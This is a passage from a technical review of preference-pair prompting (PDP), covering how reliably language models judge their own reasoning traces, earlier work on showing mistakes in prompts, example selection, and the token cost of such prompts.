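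One maths problem shows how rating solutions in groups can expose a mistake that majority voting and rating them alone miss. The problem gives three equations and asks for the smaller of two possible products of the unknowns, 576 and 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered 1/576 in 45 of its 128 attempts, but in 67 it assumed that the unknowns were greater than 1 and answered 576, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. When the model rated one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it rated the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. Buvanesh and colleagues print one call in which three of the four solutions had the wrong answer. The disagreement led the model to check whether the unknowns had to be greater than 1, and it then rated all four correctly.

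An unfinished trace often has no answer yet, so a disagreement like this may not be visible. Showing the judge the answer the model gave after each cut would help, and PDP already collects these answers.

Buvanesh and colleagues also had the model rate solutions alone and in groups of two, four and eight, and settled on groups of four. Bias was highest when the model rated solutions alone. Larger groups need fewer calls, so the same money pays for more rounds, but groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems, perhaps because the model had too much to compare at once.

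The two papers disagree about whether to pair similar solutions. Singh and colleagues got 76.3% on LiveCodeBench with their tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of about five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs did as well or better when the budget allowed many rounds. Comparisons between similar solutions were less biased on programming but gave less consistent verdicts. Such comparisons near the top of the ranking matter little for PDP, because it needs traces from opposite ends.

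Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's solutions reduced bias, lowering the share of misranked pairs from 17% to 7% on maths and from 23% to 13% on programming. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, which probably explains much of the improvement. By contrast, a judge from Google's Gemma family had about the same bias as Qwen on programming, though the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Models of similar ability therefore make partly different mistakes, so combining their judgments might catch some of them.

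### Judging unfinished traces

In most of these tests, the judge read finished work, such as a program or a written solution, but PDP would need verdicts on raw, unfinished reasoning. Buvanesh and colleagues come closest, with an experiment where the model judges its traces as it writes them.

The model starts up to 128 traces and pauses after every 2,048 tokens. It reads the unfinished traces in random groups of four, along with the number of tokens each has left. It rates from 1 to 10 how likely each trace is to reach a correct answer, under instructions to check the steps without solving the problem itself. After three rounds of rating, a program drops the lowest-rated quarter of the traces and the rest continue. This happens up to four times, so about a third of the traces survive if none finishes early.

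On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B's final accuracy was 10 points higher with this method than with the better of two alternatives, one based on token probabilities and the other on a separately trained judge. Part of that difference may come from how each method chose among the finished solutions. On AIME 2024, the method based on token probabilities did about as well as this one. Three rounds of rating gave 2 to 6 points more than one round, which is clearer evidence that the ratings contain information, since averaging wouldn't help if they were only noise.

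These results measure the accuracy of the final answer, not how often the model misranked two unfinished traces. The search also tolerates some misranking, since a good trace only has to stay out of the bottom quarter. The search first pauses at 2,048 tokens, later than any of PDP's checkpoints, which run from 100 to 1,600 tokens. A trace of 100 or 200 tokens may contain little more than a restatement of the problem, with no mistakes yet for a judge to find.

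The judge would also need a different question. A trace can be promising without being useful yet, for example if it follows a slow but sound method. The search should keep such a trace, while PDP at a 200-token checkpoint should prefer a rougher one that leads to a good answer now.

### Order, self-preference and separate criteria

A judge's verdict can depend on which solution comes first. Guan and Du (2026) measured this bias before correcting for it in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. A judge with no position bias would choose the first solution about half the time. GPT-5-mini chose it only 32% to 36% of the time when comparing GPT-5.2 solutions, depending on the benchmark, but 68% of the time when comparing maths solutions from Qwen3-8B. Because the same judge can favour either position, no fixed adjustment would correct the bias.

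Guan and Du instead have the model judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and accept the result only if the two verdicts agree. If they conflict, Guan and Du pick a winner at random, because their tournament requires one. PDP doesn't require a winner from every pair, so it could drop pairs with conflicting verdicts.

Language-model judges may also favour their own writing over that of other models. Buvanesh and colleagues list this as a known fault and cite Yang and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). In PDP, the judge wrote both traces, so a general preference for its own work can't favour one of them. It could still raise all pointwise ratings and make wrong traces look acceptable. A preference for longer text also matters less than usual, because both traces have the same token budget.

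A model may still prefer the trace that most resembles its own usual reasoning. If the model usually assumes that unknowns are greater than 1, it may rate a trace lower for not making that assumption. Swapping the order of the traces or repeating the comparison does not correct this bias.

Asking judges different questions might make the ranking more reliable. Guan and Du have five judges compare each pair of solutions on separate criteria, such as domain knowledge or edge cases, and the majority decides. With GPT-5.2 writing the solutions and GPT-5-mini judging, this method reached 82.7% on AIME problems. Taking five verdicts on which solution was better, without separate criteria, reached 69.3%. Judges who used the same criteria but approved or rejected each solution on its own reached 78.0%, so the criteria mattered more here than the side-by-side comparison.

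It is less clear that the variety of criteria explains the gain. Two of the five maths judges check general correctness, one by summarising the solution and the other by looking for mistakes. Detailed instructions may simply make a judge more careful than asking "which is better?" does.

The method also worked when the same model generated and compared the solutions. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.3% with a majority vote over its answers to 64.7% when it compared its own solutions by criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already at 88.0%, gained only 2 points.

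### Work without checkable answers

All the evidence discussed so far comes from tasks where researchers could check the model's verdicts, mostly against known answers or program tests. Self-judgement would be most valuable on tasks where nobody can check them, but the results on those tasks are worse.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the ratings differed by at least 2 points out of 5. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs of proposals, each model's result is uncertain by about 10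 percentage points either way, and almost none of the models clearly beat chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

TASTE isn't a direct test of self-judgement, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and most of the models were judging another model's work. It also measures agreement with researchers, not whether a model is right about which research would succeed. But one result is a bad sign for PDP, whose two traces always respond to the same question. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals responded to different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals respond to the same question,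 models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

### How many pairs would be upside down

PDP's prompt for trip planning has eight pairs. If the model misranks 10% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all eight are in the right order is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The other 57% of the time, at least one pair presents the worse trace as good reasoning and the better one as poor reasoning. With one pair for each of the 15 maths or science checkpoints, the chance of at least one reversed pair would be 79%.

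The same calculation works for the error rates that Buvanesh and colleagues and Baig and colleagues measured, if one treats every disagreement with the researchers in TASTE as an error:

| Judge and task | Pairs misranked | Chance of at least one inverted pair in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B on Qwen3.5-4B's maths | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B on Qwen3.5-4B's programs | 13% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B on its own maths | 17% | 77% |
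| Qwen3.5-4B on its own programs | 23% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 on research proposals | 40% | 98% |

The first four rows are for finished solutions after 20 rounds of rating, so a single verdict on an unfinished trace would probably be less reliable. But those rows cover all pairs of right and wrong solutions, including pairs with similar ratings, whereas PDP would use the pair with the widest gap in ratings, which the model should misrank less often.

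A model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Zhang and colleagues used five example trips for eight checkpoints, so if each checkpoint has one pair, at least two pairs must share a trip. A model that misunderstands a trip will probably misjudge it at several checkpoints. In the extreme case where all eight verdicts are right or wrong together, a 10% error rate means a 90% chance that every pair in the prompt is ordered correctly and a 10% chance that every pair is inverted. The average number of inverted pairs is 0.8, the same as with independent mistakes.

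Misranking rates also only cover pairs in which one solution is right and the other is wrong, so they leave out questions that the model fails every time. A judge will still rank the 64 traces for such a question, and the prompt would then present a bad trace as good reasoning. An outside check prevents this.

### Making pairs without a checker

A reasonable procedure would start by rating the traces in random groups of four, for three rounds. With 64 traces, that takes 48 calls for each question and checkpoint, or 1,920 calls for five questions and eight checkpoints. Comparing every pair once would take 80,640 calls. The model makes the pairs only once, so even a judge that uses a fair amount of compute adds little to the compute needed for each later query.

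The model would then compare the highest- and lowest-rated traces directly in both orders, and the pair would stay only if the two verdicts agreed. If each verdict is independently wrong 10% of the time, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%, so about 1.2% of the surviving pairs are inverted. The chance that at least one of eight pairs is inverted falls from 57% with a single verdict to about 9%.

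Bias reduces the benefit of repeating comparisons. If the model always misranks 5% of pairs and gets 5% of its verdicts on the rest wrong at random, its overall error rate is still about 10%, but 5.8% of the surviving pairs are inverted. The chance that a set of eight surviving pairs includes at least one inverted pair is then 38%. Further repeats with the same judge would barely change this. A second model, or separate questions about different criteria, would be more likely to expose the remaining errors.

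Dropping close comparisons should also help. In TASTE, researchers agreed 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held confidently after discussion, and to 77% for the final set, where the ratings also had to differ by at least 2 points. A model's confidence is a weaker guide, as the wrong maths solution with a rating of 10 shows, so the rating gap used to drop close comparisons should come from side-by-side ratings.

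For tasks that matter, a person could also read the final pairs once, before the prompt goes into use. The method would then no longer work without human labels, but the person would have only about 5,400 words to read, since eight pairs with budgets from 100 to 800 tokens come to 7,200 tokens.

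## Putting the comparisons into the prompt

PDP's prompt opens with a statement that the examples contrast good and poor reasoning at different checkpoints, and an instruction to follow the good approach. For trip planning, the next line defines the score as the number of satisfied constraints divided by the total. The pairs follow, from 100 tokens up to 800, each with an example question, the preferred trace, the rejected trace and both traces' scores. The prompt ends with another instruction to follow the good traces and reason step by step, and then the new question.

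The template doesn't include the budget for the new question. Zhang and colleagues use the same pairs at every budget, so a model limited to 200 tokens also gets the 800-token examples, and nothing in the prompt identifies which pair matches its limit.

The prompt also leaves out the answers that the traces led to, because Zhang and colleagues want the model to learn from the difference in reasoning, not imitate the surface of the answers. An itinerary through Tallinn and Prague is no use for a trip to other cities, and a model might copy its layout or even its route. But without the answers, the model sees a score of 20% and not the plan that received it. A trace can also still reveal the answer, as the preferred AIME trace that they print does by ending with the correct base, 211. They did not test a prompt that included the answers.

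### Whether to show mistakes

*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) put wrong reasoning in the prompt before PDP did. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a right and a wrong explanation for each of four example questions. In one, the task is to find how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The right explanation calculates 3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 52 = 624. A program made the wrong explanation by finding the numbers and equations in the right one and shuffling them, so that James writes 624 pages a week to each friend but 12 pages a year.

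Adding wrong explanations to a prompt that already had right ones raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 69.2% to 79.0%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 56.8%.

Much of that gain may have come from how a program extracted the model's final answers. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the PDP team, tried to reproduce the GSM8K result in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*. Simple improvements to the extraction code changed the scores by more than 10 points, and the wrong explanations then gave no advantage over ordinary worked examples.

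The original results contain a hint of the same problem. On SVAMP, another set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.2% with worked examples and 69.3% with examples that gave only the answer, although writing out the steps usually helps on such problems. Chia and colleagues' best single-answer result on SVAMP, with the wrong explanations included, was 81.6%. Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, got 81.8% from a later version of the same model with no examples, only an instruction to think step by step.

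Yao's own method uses no example pairs. It adds the sentence "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer" after the question, and a second prompt asks for the correct one. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 88.8%, but the 35.9% comes from a prompt that asked for the answer straight away. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, answering straight away scored 14.4%, Yao's method 73.2% and thinking step by step 75.6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having the model write out its working. On a set of common-sense questions, where steps matter less, Yao's method did best, scoring 73.8% against 71.3% for direct answers and 69.0% for thinking step by step.

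The mistakes in these two studies are artificial. Chia and colleagues shuffled the numbers in a correct solution, while Yao's models often miscalculated on purpose or ignored a detail. Yao also checked 120 problems that the method failed to solve, and in 23 of them the supposedly wrong answer was correct. PDP's rejected traces come from real attempts to solve the problem, so they should be closer to the mistakes the model will make on new questions.

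*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that showing mistakes helps. They tested seven models on four collections of maths problems. Some prompts had eight example questions with right answers, and others had the same eight questions with a wrong answer before each right one. Adding wrong answers makes a prompt longer, which might help by itself, so they also tried prompts of about the same length that had 14 questions with only right answers. The prompts with wrong answers still did better in over 80% of comparisons, even though the 14-question prompts had six extra problems.

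Those comparisons include tasks such as marking a solution right or wrong, where seeing wrong solutions obviously helps. PDP needs the model to solve new problems, where the gain was smaller. Compared with using the eight right answers alone, including the wrong ones raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points and helped in 22 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest loss was for Cohere's Command R, which fell from 77.6% to 70.1% on one benchmark.

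Alazraki and colleagues took their wrong answers from older, weaker models rather than from the models under test. Their result still gives the closest support in this earlier work for putting rejected traces in the prompt, and it suggests a modest benefit that varies between models. Zhang and colleagues compared PDP with PDP(+), a version that shows only the preferred traces, and found that PDP(+) usually did a little worse.

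### Whether to explain the mistakes

Alazraki and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the model what is wrong with a bad example. One of their prompts is about a box of four bags, with 20 cookies in each bag and 20 calories in each cookie. The wrong answer calculates 400 calories per bag and then divides by four to get 100, while the right answer multiplies 80 cookies by 20 to get 1,600. One version of the prompt includes an explanation from GPT-4 that the wrong answer divides where it should multiply. The other version omits the explanation, leaving the model to work out the error.

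The prompts without explanations did better in 88% of comparisons. When models solved new problems, the average difference was 1.9 percentage points. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that explanations may add unnecessary constraints.

They also tested whether models could work out the errors for themselves. Models marked solutions as right or wrong and explained why, and four people rated 300 of the explanations from 0 to 2 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt had only right answers and 0.98 when it had both wrong and right answers. Adding example explanations to the wrong and right answers raised it only to 1.01.

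PDP's template has the headings "Why GOOD" and "Why POOR", but the text under them only restates the score, such as 80% or 8 constraints out of 10. That may be enough, based on Alazraki and colleagues' evidence, but the cookie solutions are complete and only two or three sentences long, so the error is easy to find. PDP's traces can run to 1,600 tokens and stop mid-thought, so a model may not be able to tell which of many differences mattered.

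Zhang and colleagues' trip-planning checker already lists which constraints each plan satisfies, but they did not use this information to explain the comparisons in the prompt. The prompt could include, for example, the fact that a rejected trace led to a plan that missed the show in Bucharest. This explanation would be a fact about the plan rather than a model-generated theory about the reasoning.

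Explanations from a model would be riskier, especially for multiple-choice questions. In the GPQA pair about hydrogen atoms, neither trace reaches the right answer, so a model would have to invent a reason why the preferred trace was better.

That pair may already contain some explanation. Parts of the rejected trace read like a grader's comments, such as "They compute" before a formula and the remark that a step "is chemically impossible". If these comments were in the prompt, it included some criticism of the bad trace along with the trace itself. If someone added them for readers, the printed example isn't quite what the model wrote.

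### Choosing which examples to show

PDP's largest-gap rule makes it likely that one trace is better than the other, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparison will be useful. In the six-city example, the rejected trace treats the trip as impossible. A trace that led to a nearly correct plan might show a mistake that is more common and easier to overlook.

Using the same pairs for every question is reasonable for trip planning, where the questions all have the same form. But GPQA covers physics, chemistry and biology, so a question about quantum mechanics may follow thousands of tokens about hydrocarbons.

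An alternative is to build a collection of examples and pick the ones most like the new question. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) did this for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. The collection starts with a few human-written examples. Whenever the agent completes a training task, a program adds the record of that attempt. Before each later decision, the program retrieves the 6 or 10 most similar records, so the examples can change during a task.

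With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate on ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, from 73% to 89%. Switching to the stronger GPT-4o without growing the collection gave 88%. The same method also raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on a game about combining elements.

Some collections were much better than others, even when the agents had practised on the same tasks. An early success influences how the agent approaches later tasks, so small differences can grow. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore built five collections in parallel. After 10 training tasks, then 20, 40 and so on, they replaced the collection with the worst recent success rate with a copy of the best.

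They also rated individual examples by what happened when the agent used them:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Here τ is an example, fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the program retrieved it during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent completed that task and 0 if it failed. If the program retrieves an example six times during a successful task and twice during a failed one, its rating is 6/8, or 0.75. For each training task, the final collection keeps only the successful attempt with the highest rating. With both kinds of selection, success reached 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on database queries. On the element game, using only the ratings of individual examples worked best, with 72% success.

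These ratings address a weakness in PDP's largest-gap rule. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful attempts made poor examples because the agent had succeeded despite bad decisions. Unlike an attempt's score, which measures how well it turned out, Q measures how well the agent does after seeing it. An example that suits easy tasks will also get a high rating, so Q doesn't cleanly measure how much an example helps. But it could help PDP choose among the thousands of GPQA pairs that tie for the largest gap.

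Ratings like these need a lot of data. The 93% came after 3,500 training tasks. After 100 tasks, the same two kinds of selection gave 81%, less than the 84% from keeping every success. PDP has five example trips, so it would make more sense to build several complete prompts and compare them on some of the 800 validation questions that Zhang and colleagues set aside. That comparison would need an outside check, as would Sarukkai and colleagues' method, which relies on a success signal from the environment.

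A model can also write examples to suit each new question. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 invent a few similar problems, solve them and then answer the real question. It scored 77.0% on GSM8K, against 77.4% with human-written examples, and 33.5% on harder maths problems, against 31.2%. Nobody checked the invented solutions before the model used them. When Li and colleagues looked at 20 right and 20 wrong final answers, the examples were all correct for 13 of the right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones. Bad examples may have caused some of the wrong answers, although a hard question is also likely to lead to both bad examples and a wrong answer.

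### Raw traces or written advice

Sarukkai and colleagues kept only successes because a failed attempt usually contains some good decisions, and it is hard to tell which decisions were bad. PDP partly deals with this by putting a better trace for the same question next to the bad one, but the model still has to identify the difference anew for every query. It could instead study the mistakes once and write down what it learned.

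Zhang, Madaan and colleagues call their version of this LEAP, short for Learning Principles. It starts with the usual worked examples, three for most tasks. The model answers each example question 15 times without seeing the solution, and a program keeps the attempts with wrong final answers. For each one, the model is given its own reasoning alongside the correct reasoning and answer, then explains the error and writes a general principle for avoiding it. One version adds all these principles to the prompt with the original worked examples. In the other, the model first condenses them into about five points. The process takes roughly 34 calls to the model, and every later question gets the same principles.

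Some principles are specific, such as rounding only at the end of a calculation. Others sound vague but can still help. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included four stoves and two lamps. It counted everything and answered 14. When given a principle warning that irrelevant information can confuse the user, it left out the stoves and lamps and correctly answered 8.

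LEAP's gains were uneven. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, GPT-4 improved from 72.1% to 79.6%. It gained at most 0.6 points on GSM8K and at most 1 point on harder maths problems. Across 42 model-task combinations on a set of reasoning puzzles, at least one of LEAP's two versions beat ordinary worked examples in 37, and both did in 24.

Advice can also be too narrow or go unused. Google's Gemini Pro wrote principles that were correct but too specific to the examples they came from, and its accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 28.3% to 25.5% or lower. Llama-2-chat-70B got worse at maths with both its own principles and GPT-4's, so the quality of the advice wasn't the only problem. Newer models follow instructions much better, so this limitation may matter less now.

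LEAP needs correct worked solutions, a stricter requirement than PDP's. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, removed the outside check. Their agents browse websites or fix software, and collect written lessons as they go:

1. When a new task arrives, a program finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
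3. The same model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing a correct answer.
4. The model writes up to three lessons. After an apparent success it explains what worked, and after an apparent failure it explains how to avoid the problem.
5. The program adds the lessons to the collection, without removing any old ones.

On WebArena, a benchmark of 684 web tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it rose by 4.6 points with Flash and 3.4 points with Pro. These final scores were based on known answers that the agents didn't see.

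On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own attempts correctly 72.7% of the time. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues then simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the correct verdicts. Success rates were similar with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

This is encouraging for self-judgement, but errors might harm PDP more. A model that mistakes a success for a failure may still write sensible advice, such as checking every page of an order history, whereas if PDP reverses a pair, the prompt presents the worse trace as the one to follow.

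The same shopping tasks provide some evidence on how to use failures. Without any memory of past tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time:

| What the agent keeps | From successes only | With failures added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records of past attempts | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Reusable routines | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Written lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Failures helped most as written lessons, though the gain of 3.2 points amounts to only six tasks. The raw records also differ from PDP's pairs because they don't put a failure next to a success on the same task.

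A variant of ReasoningBank does make that comparison. The agent attempts each task five times, and the model compares what the successful attempts had in common and where the others went wrong, then writes up to five lessons in total. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 48.8% to 51.8%, counting one randomly chosen attempt at each task. This is perhaps the closest existing test of PDP's central idea without an outside check, except that the model gets the comparison's conclusions instead of the traces.

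The agent succeeded less often when the program retrieved lessons from more past shopping tasks. Its success rate was 49.7% with one past task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Sarukkai and colleagues got good results with 6 to 10 retrieved examples, so no single number is best in every case. Still, PDP's use of one pair per checkpoint is based on the number of checkpoints, not on a test of how many pairs help.

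Raw traces sometimes work better than written advice. PDP usually did better than LEAP when Zhang and colleagues compared them. A written principle is much shorter than a trace, but it can lose details that the trace preserves.

### What the examples cost

Zhang and colleagues describe the added cost of PDP as minimal because the model makes the pairs only once. Their cost analysis covers making the pairs but not reading them. Each trip-planning query has to include two traces at every checkpoint:

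2 × (100 + 200 + … + 800) = 7,200 tokens.

For maths and science, with 15 checkpoints, the total is

2 × (200 + 300 + … + 1,600) = 27,000 tokens.

These totals leave out the example questions. The six-city question has about 175 words, so eight questions of that length would add nearly 1,900 tokens. Even without the questions, the examples are 9 times as long as the longest trip-planning trace they are meant to improve, and 17 times as long for maths and science.

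The model wrote at most 1.3 million tokens in the 320 traces for the example trips, and it reads that many in prompts after about 180 queries.

Reading a token takes less computation time than writing one, because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. Commercial services usually charge several times more for output. The table assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that a token from a stored prompt costs a tenth as much as an ordinary input token:

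| | Trip planning | Maths and science |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of example traces per query | 7,200 | 27,000 |
| Longest reasoning budget | 800 | 1,600 |
| Output tokens for the same price | 1,440 | 5,400 |
| Output tokens for the same price, with a stored prompt | 144 | 540 |

If the prompt isn't stored, the trip-planning examples cost almost as much as two extra 800-token traces, and the maths examples cost more than three extra 1,600-token traces. Someone who limits reasoning to save money should therefore compare PDP at 800 tokens with ordinary prompting at about 2,240, or with a choice among several attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare methods at equal reasoning budgets rather than at equal total cost.

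Prompt caching makes PDP much cheaper. When many prompts begin with the same text, a service can process that text once and reuse the stored results, usually at a large discount. This suits PDP because its pairs come first and never change. With caching, under the table's assumptions, the pairs would cost the same as 144 or 540 extra tokens of reasoning.

The discount depends on regular use, because services delete stored results after a while and the next query then has to process the examples again. Caching also doesn't shorten the prompt. The model still draws on all 27,000 tokens as it writes each new one, which uses memory and leaves less room for a long question. Choosing different examples for every question, as Sarukkai and colleagues do, would lose most of the saving, because the prompts would no longer begin with the same text.

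If the limit is waiting time rather than money, the case for PDP is stronger even without caching, because a model can usually process 7,200 input tokens in less time than it takes to generate 800.

There are several ways to shorten the prompt. Dropping the rejected traces, as in PDP(+), halves it. A user who always stops the model at 300 tokens could keep only the 300-token pair, which has 600 tokens of traces. If the same two traces were the best and worst at every checkpoint, one pair of 800-token traces with the checkpoints marked would need 1,600 tokens instead of 7,200. Five LEAP principles of about 25 words each would take fewer than 200 tokens, plus the worked examples that LEAP keeps in the prompt.

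## What a model learns from pairs in its prompt

Preference pairs could improve a model's answers in two ways. The model may work out what makes the preferred traces better and apply that to the new question. Or it may only learn from the pairs what format to use, how long to reason and what kind of problem to expect. Any decent traces could provide that information, so most of the work of scoring and ranking them would be wasted.

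In trip planning, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned from the comparison or only from the preferred example. The six-city trip is possible only because a travel day counts for both cities. A model that doesn't apply this rule will treat many trips as impossible, but it could learn the rule from one example. Its score would then rise sharply without any help from the comparison. GPT-OSS-120B's results fit this explanation, since its final trip score more than doubled with or without the rejected traces in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five example trips while making the pairs, but it isn't clear whether the ordinary prompt in their tests included any.

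### How a network could learn from a ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can in principle learn from ranked examples without changing its weights. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices between two clips.

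The Plackett-Luce model extends this formula to a ranking of any length. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. For N responses numbered from best to worst, with values r₁ to r_N, the probability of the ranking is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ N) = ∏ᵢ exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_N)).

If three responses have values of 2, 1 and 0, the best one ranks first with probability 0.67, and the second then ranks above the third with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

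In the theorem, a response is a list of numbers, and the network has to guess the correct list. Its context contains several responses to the same question, each with a reward that shows how good it is. The ranking model values a response by how close it is to the current guess, so a good guess makes the observed ranking probable. The ranking loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, lowers a loss by repeated small steps in the direction that reduces it fastest. For a single pair, one step changes the guess g to

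g + 2ηβ(y₁ − y₂).

Here y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, η is the step size, and β is the probability that the current guess gives to the wrong order. The guess therefore moves in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, and it moves further when the ranking was unexpected. If the preferred response is 3, the rejected one is 1 and the current guess is 2, then β is 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves the guess to 2.2.

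A transformer can carry out this step with attention, the mechanism that lets it combine information from different parts of its input. One attention head picks out the response with the higher reward. Another averages the two responses, weighted by their current probabilities. The difference between the two results gives the update. One layer with two heads is enough for a pair. For a ranking of N responses, the proof uses N − 1 blocks, each with three heads and a small network. Each block handles the best remaining response and then masks it from the next block.

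The theorem makes several assumptions that don't hold for a prompt with eight preference pairs:

- The correct answer is a linear function of the question, and all the responses are numerical. Subtracting one response from another gives a direction for improvement, but two reasoning traces can differ in hundreds of ways, and nothing marks the one that mattered.
- All the responses answer the same question that the network has to answer. PDP's pairs are about other trips, so the model has to find a lesson that transfers. Wang, Wu and colleagues discuss several questions only as an extension.
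- Each reward is part of the same input unit as its response. In PDP, the model has to connect a label such as "CSR=0.8" (the share of constraints satisfied) with up to 800 tokens of text.
- The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them.

Depth is less of a problem. Ranking 16 traces would take 15 blocks, and the smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers.

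Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained a 20-layer transformer on artificial problems of this kind. Its error fell as they added examples. Ordinary gradient descent did better with only a few examples, but by 14 examples the transformer did slightly better. Replacing some of the rewards with random numbers raised the error substantially, which shows that the network was using the rewards. A network can therefore learn from a ranking if its training consists of such problems, but a general language model's training may never have required this skill.

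Their tests with real language models used a simpler procedure, in which a model answers a question about people from different social groups, criticises its answer and tries again. Written criticism helped more than a numerical score, but PDP's prompt has only scores. A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even when the criticism was correct.

### Swapping the labels

Swapping the labels is a direct test of whether a model uses them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* with reward models, which score responses instead of writing them. These models have to predict a particular user's preferences. One user might value helpfulness most and another honesty, so they can prefer different responses to the same prompt. The model sees four of the user's earlier comparisons, with the chosen and rejected responses labelled, and then scores two responses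 to a new prompt.

The researchers swapped the labels in some of the comparisons without changing the text. They kept only the cases in which every user whose preferences matched the new labels would prefer the opposite response to the new prompt. A model that used the labels perfectly would always change its prediction. On average, the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right.

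An instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The researchers added it in both training and testing for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With two types of user, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0%. With four types, it fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.8%.

These reward models had hardly learned the task. With two types of user, the Qwen model reached 97% accuracy on its training data but only 53% on new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Each training case came with its own selection of earlier comparisons, so a model could also have memorised which answer went with each selection. The low rate of changed predictions may therefore reflect poor training more than a general limit on what models can learn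 from examples.

The comparisons did contain usable information. When the researchers used them to make small, temporary changes to the model's weights, accuracy on new comparisons rose to 75%, and 78% of predictions changed after a label swap, averaged over all their tests.

This result may not apply to PDP for other reasons too. The larger of the two reward models has only about a billion weights, while PDP's models include one with 120 billion. The reward models also had to learn personal tastes, which only the labels reveal. A capable model, however, can often tell without a label that a trace that gives up on a possible trip is worse than one that solves it. It might learn from the contrast alone, or ignore a label that is obviously wrong.

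Simpler tests of reversed labels have given mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models shown film reviews with reversed sentiment labels followed the reversed rule only about 52% of the time, close to chance for two labels. The examples disrupted the models' usual labelling without teaching them the new rule. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights learned some reversed labels, such as when "hate" and "non-hate" were swapped, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

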